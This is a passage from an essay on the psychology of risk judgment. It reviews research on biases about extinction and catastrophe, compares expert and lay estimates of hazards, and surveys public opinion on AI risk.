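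Wiener's title alludes to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by overusing it. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a Cambridge research center's summary of a lecture he gave, notes that societies can overcome that problem if they learn from experience to act together. Societies have no such experience with a catastrophe that has never happened.

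Experience of milder events can even mislead people. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) cites research suggesting that people on flood plains treat the worst flood they have recently seen as about the worst they need to worry about. Dams and levees stop minor floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the floods that still get through do so much more damage that average yearly losses rise.

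But people can also recall events from fiction. Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, complains that news stories on the subject cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, suggest that a film about killer robots could make AI seem more dangerous and a flattering film less dangerous. They reviewed research on biases in general and did not test this prediction.

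Deterrence depends on what happens after a disaster. A company that might have to pay for an explosion has a reason to prevent it, but no court could collect damages for a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. After ordinary disasters, people may be too ready to assign blame. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) about a city that had not guarded against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge. Among people who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76 percent thought the flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57 percent judged the city negligent. Such judgments may be unfair, but they give other cities a reason to be careful, and after human extinction nobody would be left to make them.

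Wiener concludes that the best argument for taking precautions is that societies cannot learn about these catastrophes from experience, not that the risk is uncertain. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. He expects experts to worry more than the public about these catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for hazards people have experienced.

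### Insensitivity to the number of victims

Psychic numbing is the idea that large numbers of deaths leave people unmoved. In *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, Slovic (2006) asks why people who would try hard to rescue one person become indifferent when that person is one of many.

Surveys have often found that the amount people say they would pay to prevent a harm hardly depends on its size. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), reported by Yudkowsky, three groups said how much extra tax they would accept to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The amounts are not proportional when human lives are at stake either. Carson and Mitchell (1995) found that people would pay $3.78 to remove a risk from chlorinated drinking water, and $15.23 when the stated number of deaths was about 600 times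 higher.

If concern kept growing at that rate, people would pay only about seven times as much to prevent 8 billion deaths as to prevent a million. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data from one survey. People's budgets may also explain part of the survey's result, since a payment 600 times larger would have been nearly $2,300. Some respondents may have named a sum to express general support for clean water, not to value each life.

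Other experiments vary the proportion of people saved. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, reported that people thought it better to save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to replicate that experiment three times and found the opposite each time. FORRT's replication atlas classes the overall outcome as mixed, because Ziano and colleagues also repeated a second experiment from the original work.

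Findings about single victims have held up less well. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, suggested that compassion may start to decline with the second person in danger. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports two experiments in which the number of victims made no significant difference to people's feelings, willingness to donate or support for policies. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, compared donations to identified victims with donations to victims described by statistics. Maier and colleagues repeated that work in 2024 and found no evidence that people favor an identified victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, tested 2,003 Americans and failed to replicate the result of a similar experiment.

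The evidence therefore suggests that people's concern often grows much more slowly than the number of victims, but does not reliably collapse as soon as there is more than one. Slower growth in concern reflects how bad people consider a harm, and does not show that they underestimate its probability. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt from a 2018 draft on AI safety, notes that insensitivity to scale can lead people to overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it.

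### Losing most people or everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was larger, because only the second war would end human history.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his prediction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the difference between the second and third. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion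 deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Anyone who considers the second difference greater must care about something besides the number of deaths.

Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to different versions of the question. Of the participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, the table shows the share who thought the second difference was greater.

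| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| A catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| A catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| The question asks people to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors eventually recover and have a very long, happy future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the future. When the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, more people thought the loss of the last 20 percent was the greater one, though the sterility result in the American sample could be due to chance. A reminder about the future also changed many answers. 24 of 28 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause gave Parfit's answer without a reminder.

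Because the reminder specified what to consider, some participants may have taken it as a hint. It also mentioned that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. Someone who had assumed civilization would never recover from losing 80 percent of its people had good reason to regard the first difference as enormous. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants still judged the first difference to be greater, as Parfit thought most people would. They may value living people more than people who do not yet exist, which is a moral position rather than a mistake about risk.

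### High estimates and low priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that people do not give extinction the tiny probability that might be expected if it were too hard to imagine. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction within about a century was 5 percent among 185 Americans and 15 percent among 143 Chinese participants. About three-quarters of each group put it at 1 percent or more. Coleman and colleagues compare this with a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risks, whose median was 6 percent for this century.

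Yet 251 other Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth among eight public priorities, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median respondent in the first American group said the chance of extinction would have to be 30 percent for preventing it to deserve the highest priority.

People's answers were not very consistent. In that first group, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But 71 percent said the probability required to make it the highest priority was higher than their own estimate, which implies that reducing the risk should not be the highest priority. So at least a third gave both answers.

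Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some first considered how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be before it deserved top priority. This lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but did not significantly raise the priority they gave extinction over other problems. In another experiment, participants took a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by consequences. Their priorities did not change either, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people who had not taken the lesson. The lesson contained no new evidence about extinction, so its effect suggests that people do not hold their estimates firmly.

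These results resemble laboratory findings on rare losses, in which students overestimated the chance of a loss but chose as if it hardly mattered. But people may give preventing extinction a low priority for reasons other than numbing. They may doubt that governments know how to reduce the risk, or think that they owe more to people who are suffering now.

### Yudkowsky's survey of biases

When Yudkowsky wrote his survey in 2008, psychologists had not yet run experiments specifically on existential risk. He applied general findings on judgment to the subject and assured readers that these findings were robust, but some have held up better than others.

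He relied on a link between news coverage and estimates of deaths, but Pachur found little evidence of it in later data. He also relied on four effects of information about technologies, and Efendic and colleagues replicated three of them.

His section on overconfidence describes a follow-up to the Oregon study of causes of death, in which people gave the odds that their answers were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 percent of the time. This is a reason to doubt anyone who dismisses a catastrophe as a one-in-a-million event on intuition alone, and equally anyone who is almost certain it will happen.

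### How detail makes a story more believable

A scenario can never be more probable than any one of its parts, but people often judge that it is, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman had 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Of these students, 89 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

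Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. To rule out such misreadings, Tversky and Kahneman had 125 students choose a sequence of colors to bet on, using a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students would win $25 if their sequence came up in 20 rolls. Sixty-five percent chose a sequence of six colors over a sequence of five, although the longer one was the shorter one with a green roll added at the front. The extra green roll made the sequence look more typical of the die, but it also made the sequence less likely to come up.

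People also make this error when they forecast events and value insurance. One group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than another group gave to a break in relations for any reason. Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked business students who were about to travel to Thailand what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, they would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip.

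Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers a more general account. People judge descriptions of events, and each description has some degree of support, *s*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems:

judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(not A))

Listing the ways an event could happen tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose "a global catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has 9, so a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. If she then considers war, disease and a technological accident separately, and each has a support of 0.8, the total is 2.4. Her estimate rises to 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 9), or 21 percent.

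The same thing can happen with reassurances. If listing the reasons a catastrophe will not occur doubles the support for safety to 18, the judged probability of catastrophe falls from 10 to about 5 percent. Yudkowsky warns about detailed reassurances that depend on every safeguard working. Five independent safeguards that are each 90 percent reliable will all work only 59 percent of the time.

### Three steps and four routes

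Someone might warn that, sometime this century, a laboratory will create a deadly and highly contagious virus, the virus will escape, and health authorities will fail to contain it. Suppose an analyst estimates a 50 percent chance that a laboratory creates the virus, a 40 percent chance that it escapes if created, and a 30 percent chance that authorities fail to contain it if it escapes. The table shows how different readers might use these figures.

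| What the reader does | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the three figures | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 6% |
| Averages them, going by how plausible the story sounds | (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) ÷ 3 | 40% |
| Raises each figure by 20 points | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 21% |
| Lowers each figure by 20 points | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Adds three other independent routes to a similar catastrophe, each as likely as this one | 1 − 0.94⁴ | 22% |

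If the analyst is right, a reader who judges the scenario by how plausible it sounds will give it nearly seven times the correct probability. This supports skepticism about detailed predictions of disaster. But underestimates multiply too, so a reader who is a little too skeptical about every step will end up with a tenth of the correct probability.

A skeptic can also go wrong by treating the steps as independent. A laboratory reckless enough to create the virus may also be careless about storing it, so the escape rate for laboratories in general would be too low an estimate of the chance that the virus escapes.

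The question in the last row is different because a catastrophe could happen in ways other than the one in the virus story. A critic can therefore show that the story is improbable without showing that a catastrophe is improbable. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52 percent.

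### Finding the direction of the error

Counting the biases on each side doesn't show which error is more common, because a count leaves out how large each bias is. Experiments can measure a bias for a particular question, but its size may change with the wording, as the estimates of extinction did. For catastrophes that have never happened, such as the rarest reactor accidents, there is no record to check the final estimate against.

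As with the influenza estimates, the inconsistency does not show which answer is wrong. The forecasters who considered only a break in relations may not have thought of an invasion. In that case their estimate was too low, and the detailed scenario improved the other group's judgment by mentioning one. If the invasion was far-fetched, the detail misled the group that read it. Deciding between these explanations requires knowledge of Soviet policy in the early 1980s.

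People's own standards provide a partial test of whether governments do enough to reduce extinction risks. The median answers in Coleman's first American group were that the world spends 2 percent of its income on reducing these risks and should spend 11 percent. By that standard, governments do too little. But people who compare extinction directly with hospitals and schools rank it much lower, so the result depends on the question.

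The evidence shows that people do not generally treat extinction as almost impossible, and that their fairly high estimates do not lead them to make it their top priority. Neither finding shows whether 5 percent is too high or too low. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a critic may find a novel about an asteroid impact overwrought, but estimating the yearly chance of an impact requires studying astronomy and the record of past impacts.

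## Whether experts judge risk without these biases

People who study hazards for a living might avoid the errors that laypeople make. The usual evidence that they do is a table in Slovic's 1987 article, which shows how the three lay groups and the panel of experts in *Rating the Risks* ranked the 30 hazards. Some of the ranks are below, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | Experts | Club members | League of Women Voters | Students |
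|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Handguns | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Surgery | 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| X-rays | 7 | 24 | 22 | 17 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 9 | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| Swimming | 10 | 17 | 19 | 30 |
| Police work | 17 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Nuclear power | 20 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 12 | 15 | 22 |

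All four groups placed motor vehicles, handguns and smoking among the five riskiest items. The lay groups disagreed with one another as well as with the experts. The students ranked pesticides fourth, for example, and the club members ranked them fifteenth.

### Fifteen experts

The expert panel had only 15 members, chosen from around the United States because they worked on risk assessment. They included a geographer, an environmental policy analyst, an economist, a lawyer, a biologist, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials. The published description mentions no reactor engineer, so it was not nuclear specialists who ranked nuclear power twentieth. Most of the panel probably knew little more about mountain climbing or police work than the League members did.

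The expert panel's ratings followed yearly deaths more closely than the lay groups' ratings did. The correlation with yearly deaths was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups, whose ratings also reflected dread and the potential for disaster. The experts evidently knew roughly how many people each hazard killed.

But yearly deaths are only one reasonable measure of danger. Suppose climbing kills 30 of 30,000 climbers each year, while swimming kills 3,000 of 100 million swimmers. Swimming causes 100 times as many deaths, but a climber is about 33 times as likely to die as a swimmer. Someone who ranks climbing above swimming because of the danger to each participant is not mistaken. The experts ranked climbing next to last, which makes sense if they were thinking of the national death toll.

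The death figure for nuclear power came from analysts' models, so the panel's agreement with it is not independent evidence that the panel was right.

### Tests of accuracy

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from other people, or more accurately.

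Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, explain some of the reasons. Most of the nine studies had not measured accuracy, and none had matched the experts and laypeople on age, sex, education and similar traits, all of which are related to risk ratings. A later Dutch study of the millennium bug, a feared computer failure at the start of the year 2000, also compared unmatched groups. Of its computer experts, 93 percent were men and 88 percent were highly educated, compared with 63 and 41 percent of its laypeople. If the experts were less worried, their knowledge of computers might not have been the reason. But Thomson and colleagues acknowledge that matching has a drawback, because a sample of computer experts with the same proportion of women as the general public would not have resembled the profession.

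Rowe and Wright concluded that evidence was lacking, so better studies might still show that experts are more accurate. They and Fergus Bolger then ran such a study. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared students with insurance underwriters, who decide whether to insure people and at what price. Participants estimated how likely people are to die from various conditions, and how likely each condition is to kill someone who has it, instead of giving risk ratings.

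The underwriters did better on several measures, but only slightly. Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order, but they overestimated the chances of death and underestimated the ratios between them. Students' estimates of death tolls were compressed in a similar way. Years of work with deadly risks had not given the underwriters an accurate sense of the numbers, though they can look up mortality figures when they need them, so they may do their jobs better than these answers suggest.

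Thomson and colleagues found a clearer advantage among Turkish army helicopter pilots. They compared 36 experienced pilots, who had flown an average of 2,412 hours, with 28 trainees, who had flown an average of 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each kind had occurred.

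| Incident | Share of recorded incidents | Pilots' rating | Trainees' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a wire, water or the ground in very low flight | 11.1% | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Drop in power | 11.1% | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Breakage of the tail rotor shaft | 3.7% | 81.3 | 74.8 |
| Lightning strike | 0% | 48.5 | 68.9 |
| Bird strike | 0% | 30.3 | 46.3 |
| Electrical failure | 0% | 29.6 | 49.8 |

On average, a pilot's risk ratings had a correlation of 0.29 with the incidents' frequencies, and a trainee's had a correlation of −0.04. Even 0.29 is low, apparently because the pilots also considered how badly each incident might end. Among incidents of similar frequency, they gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone.

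The pilots outperformed the trainees most on incidents that had never occurred, which the trainees rated as considerably riskier than the pilots did. Thomson and colleagues suggest that the trainees' courses covered rare and common accidents about equally, which made the rare ones too easy to recall. Alternatively, the pilots may have become complacent. They had flown for years without a serious lightning strike, and in laboratory gambles such experience leads people to give rare events too little weight. The record is too small to show whether the pilots were complacent. Its percentages correspond to only about 81 incidents in all, so a type of incident that never appears in it could still pose a small danger.

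Pilots and trainees with more flying hours were also more willing to take risks in imagined situations, such as going far off course to evacuate casualties after a generator had failed (a correlation of 0.42). The researchers thought that skill might have made the pilots overconfident, but the pilots were also about 11 years older than the trainees, and some risks may be reasonable for a skilled pilot but not for a trainee.

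### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists know facts about chemicals that much of the public does not. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic reported the survey in full in 1992. The toxicologists understood that almost anything is poisonous in a large enough dose and that a small enough dose of a dangerous chemical may do no harm. Many laypeople thought of chemicals as either safe or dangerous, whatever the dose. Fewer than half of the Portland residents, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, recognized that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer.

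The toxicologists were sharply divided, however, over whether animal tests can predict if a chemical will harm people, a question central to their own science. Regulators rely heavily on these tests, but many of the toxicologists doubted that they could make such predictions. The public was similarly divided.

The toxicologists' answers also varied with their employers. Those in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. They were somewhat more confident in animal tests in general, but when a test indicated that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident than the other toxicologists that the result applied to people. Laypeople, by contrast, trusted animal tests much more when the tests found cancer.

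A toxicologist might doubt such results because animals in cancer tests often receive very large doses, which may cause tumors that ordinary exposure would not. But this reason applies equally to toxicologists in government and in companies, so it does not explain why the two groups disagreed.

Surveys in other countries found similar divisions. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that toxicologists' technical judgments were associated with their employer, sex and general outlook on society. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* surveyed British toxicologists and found that those in industry again had more favorable attitudes toward chemicals than those in universities. Respondents who read summaries of the same animal studies disagreed considerably about how toxic the chemicals were.

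An employer may influence what scientists believe, but scientists may also choose an employer that suits views they already hold. Lynn (1986) found links between scientists' political values, their place of work and their scientific beliefs. Industry scientists tended to be more conservative, even after she allowed for age, sex, region, religion and family background. A conservative chemist may have been less worried about pesticides before a pesticide company hired him. Either way, it is hard to settle a dispute by asking "the experts", because the answer will depend partly on which experts one asks.

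### Overconfident experts

Specialists can also be too sure of their estimates. *Facts vs. Fears*, by Slovic and colleagues, describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50 percent chance of including the true height, and none of the seven ranges included it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the odds against this would have been 127 to 1. Their errors were probably not independent, because all seven were judging the same embankment and may have made the same mistake, but a shared mistake is still worrying for a government that relies on a consensus of engineers.

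Physicists have made similar errors when measuring constants of nature. In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed the available experiments and recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometers a second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so his error was four times his stated margin. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared many past measurements with later, more accurate ones and found that physicists had often underestimated their uncertainty. Physicists' careful methods for estimating error work best for sources of error they already know about.

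Experts can overlook possible causes of failure as well. Slovic and colleagues asked students why a car might fail to start. Some students saw a diagram with six main causes and a category for all other problems, and they attributed 7.8 percent of failures to that last category. Others saw the diagram without three of the main causes. The share they attributed to "other" problems should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing causes.

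The engineers who build dams and reactors draw much larger diagrams of this kind. Leaving out a cause of failure usually makes the system look safer than it is. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976. A congressional committee blamed engineers who had been certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction. About 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, yet engineers typically did not calculate a new dam's probability of failure.

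Overconfidence matters most when the estimated probability is very small. Suppose an engineer calculates that a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year. If there is a 10 percent chance that she has missed something and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is:

(0.9 × 0.00001) + (0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00011

That is about 1 in 9,000, or 11 times her original figure, even though her calculation is probably right. This argument cannot justify just any fear, because someone still has to estimate how likely such a mistake is and how bad it would be.

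Lennart Sjöberg, who criticized the psychometric model, has also disputed the idea that experts judge risk by deaths alone. In *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception* (2002), he pointed out that much of the evidence for it came from the original panel of 15. In his own Swedish data, specialists in nuclear waste rated its risks far lower than the public did, but much the same considerations seemed to explain both groups' ratings. He also reported that experts' ratings were especially low for hazards in their own field and closer to the public's for others. Their knowledge could explain this, but so could loyalty to their profession or a sense that they controlled the hazard.

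### When experience improves judgment

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts with good calibration, meaning that when they give events a 30 percent chance, those events happen about 30 percent of the time. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in 1977 that American forecasters' rain probabilities came close to this ideal. The forecasters had computer models and long records of past weather, and they found out the next day whether they had been right.

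Thomson and colleagues describe a framework from Bolger and Wright (1994) in which experts are likely to judge well if the task resembles their daily work and they can learn from good data and feedback about past judgments. When both conditions are missing, there is no reason to expect experts to judge better than people with no experience. Feedback also seems to have helped experts judge horse-racing odds and interest rates.

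The lack of feedback is a serious problem for anyone who estimates the chance of a single event. Suppose that in a dry week, one weather forecaster gave a 5 percent chance of rain each day and another gave 50 percent. Each dry day was 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, times as probable under the first forecast. If the days are independent, seven dry days favor the first forecaster by 1.9⁷, or about 89 to 1. Now suppose one engineer gives a 5 percent chance that a new technology will cause a disaster within 20 years, and another gives 50 percent. After 20 years without a disaster, the evidence favors the first engineer by only 1.9 to 1.

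Experts can sometimes also learn about rare accidents from investigations. Thomson and colleagues note that after each helicopter accident, a committee of officers, experienced pilots and technicians went to the site, worked out the causes and sent a report to every unit. Pilots therefore learned from crashes they had never seen. Some risks also stay much the same for years, as the chance of a hydraulic failure in a particular type of helicopter might, so a single well-investigated accident can be informative for a long time.

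A new technology may have had no serious accidents for experts to investigate, and if engineers redesign it every year, old failures may be a poor guide to the latest version. AI specialists face both difficulties when they make forecasts.

The specialists' knowledge is still useful. A reactor engineer can describe how a cooling system might fail and which safeguards would have to fail with it, and a layperson usually cannot. Specialists can also rule out mistaken ideas, as the toxicologists could about small doses. But estimating the probability of failure is a different skill, and it does not automatically improve with practice at understanding how systems work.

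### Values, trust and choice of career

If experts are not always much better at estimating probabilities, part of their disagreement with the public must have another cause. One cause is a difference in values, as with the official and the resident in the fuel depot example.

Another is trust. Most people cannot check the safety of a reactor, so they have to decide whether to believe those who run it. In a 2000 study, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people who trusted the authorities saw less risk in hazards they knew little about, but trust made little difference for familiar hazards. Specialists often know the operators personally and can inspect the evidence, so they have less need to rely on trust, though they may also trust their colleagues too readily.

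Career choice can make experts and other people disagree about a risk even when they know the same things. Suppose that half of 1,000 engineering graduates think a technology is dangerous and half think it is safe. If 20 percent of those who think it safe go to work on it, but only 5 percent of those who think it dangerous do, the field gains 100 people who think it safe and 25 who think it dangerous. A survey of these 125 specialists would find that 80 percent consider the technology safe, even if none of them had learned anything more about its risks since graduating. Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who already fear a technology may make a career of studying its dangers.

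### White men and cultural cognition

Differences between social groups also contribute to the gap, because many technical professions are mostly male. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated the health risks of 25 hazards. White men gave lower average ratings than white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women. The difference came mostly from about 30 percent of the white men, who rated the risks as extremely low. These men tended to be better educated, richer and more conservative than other respondents, and to trust institutions and authorities more.

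The survey did not compare anyone's ratings with actual harm, so it cannot show whether these men underestimated the risks or everyone else overestimated them. The men may also have faced less danger, since wealthier people can more easily avoid living beside a chemical plant. A Swedish study by Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid (2011) gives some support to explanations based on social position. In Sweden, where the sexes are relatively equal, it found little difference in perceived risk between native-born men and women, but people with foreign backgrounds saw more risk than natives did.

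Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, and his colleagues have a different explanation, which they call cultural cognition. They argue that people tend to accept or dismiss evidence about a danger according to whether it supports their group's way of life. They place people on two scales, one from hierarchical (comfortable with differences in rank and authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian (believing society should put collective needs ahead of individual freedom). An individualist who admires business may resist evidence that industry causes harm, because accepting it would invite regulation. An egalitarian may readily accept the same evidence because it confirms her suspicion of powerful companies.

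In 2007 Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues tested this explanation on about 1,800 Americans. White men's unusually low concern about environmental dangers and guns was concentrated among those with hierarchical and individualist views. The researchers argued that these men were protecting activities on which their status depended. In 2012 Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were no closer to agreeing with one another about climate change. Greater knowledge and skill went with more worry among egalitarian communitarians and less among hierarchical individualists. Technical knowledge alone may therefore not remove the influence of values.

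Critics doubt how much this theory explains. Sjöberg found that measures of cultural outlook accounted for only a small part of the variation in individual risk ratings, often 5 to 10 percent. Sander van der Linden argued in 2016 that the theory is partly circular. Its scales include questions about government regulation and equality, so they may measure political attitudes that already include opinions on environmental risks. If so, finding that these attitudes predict concern about pollution would explain little.

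James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a different objection in 2019. Two people who both want the truth can draw opposite conclusions from the same report if they trust different sources. Someone who believes that government scientists have often exaggerated dangers has reason to discount their next warning, even if she has no wish to protect her group. Most studies of climate opinion, they argued, could not distinguish such differences in trust from a desire to reach a particular conclusion. The same difficulty arises with the toxicologists. Those in industry may have doubted the cancer results because the results threatened their employers, or because their work had made them more skeptical of how well such tests apply to people.

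## How the public and specialists judge AI risk

The case for discounting warnings about AI depends on people seeing AI as new, dreaded and beyond their control, much as members of the League of Women Voters saw nuclear power in 1978. A direct test would have people rate AI on the original psychometric scales, alongside hazards such as reactors and handguns, but studies that apply the psychometric paradigm to AI have usually measured something else.

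### AI on psychometric scales

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), members of the German public rated statements about AI's possible effects. They saw the most risk in criminal misuse, surveillance of private life and warfare. All three involve people using AI against other people, rather than an AI escaping its makers' control. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) applied the same method in Germany and China.

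*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared the public with academic AI experts, who saw less risk. In judging AI's overall value, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. If a use of AI scored 6 for both benefit and risk, the public would value it at 6 − 3 = 3 and the experts at 6 − 2 = 4. The two groups would therefore value the technology differently even if they agreed on its risks and benefits. Both also gave risk less weight than benefit, which would be surprising if dread dominated their judgment.

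In the Japanese survey *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, Tanibe (2026) asked separately how likely and how serious each AI-related problem was. Examples included companies training AI on people's social media posts and online purchases.

Other researchers have borrowed parts of the paradigm. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* treats dread as a counterpart to the importance of a task's consequences. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* examines how risky people think AI's errors would be in different tasks, and notes that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but takes this from earlier work rather than measuring it.

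Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI, and put 29.1 percent in a group they called "Extreme Alarm". The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it thought local driving dangers were, including speeding and drunk driving. Novelty cannot easily explain this pattern, because traffic is among the most familiar hazards. Rafe and colleagues think broad worldviews shape both kinds of concern. Some people may also worry more in general, or choose stronger answers in surveys.

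None of these studies places AI on Slovic's map. It is plausible that people see AI as a dreaded, unknown hazard, but describing AI as new and hard to control is not enough to show that they do.

### Concern as AI becomes familiar

Public concern about AI has not faded so far, although we would expect it to fade with familiarity if people worried mainly because AI was new. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, discussed several large American surveys in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 percent in 2021.

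A University of Pennsylvania team tested the novelty explanation over a shorter period. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Americans viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mostly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. These views did not significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, even though AI had become more common in daily life. One year is a short time for attitudes to change, so this is only modest evidence against the novelty explanation.

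The early internet was also new, but it caused less alarm. Yam told Wiblin that in a 1999 Pew poll, when about 40 percent of people were online, 62 percent said they liked having so much information. She suggested that people had chosen to use the internet, whereas they may encounter AI without knowing it. In Pew's recent surveys, 61 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Control and voluntary exposure may therefore matter more than newness, though Yam cautioned that the two technologies are hard to compare.

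Other evidence shows people warming to AI. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 valid answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and scored them with language models. The metaphors mostly suggested something friendly and capable, and their warmth rose by 41 percent over the period. But the question was about how AI works, so someone who compared it to a library might still have feared what it would do to society.

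People can find AI useful and still consider it dangerous. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful. If people judged both usefulness and danger by a single good or bad feeling about AI, few should have given both answers, but the totals do not show how many did.

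### Present harms and distant catastrophes

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some critics' worry that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this objection in 2025 with three online experiments in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and the study had 10,800 participants, according to the abstract that Neuroscience News reprinted.

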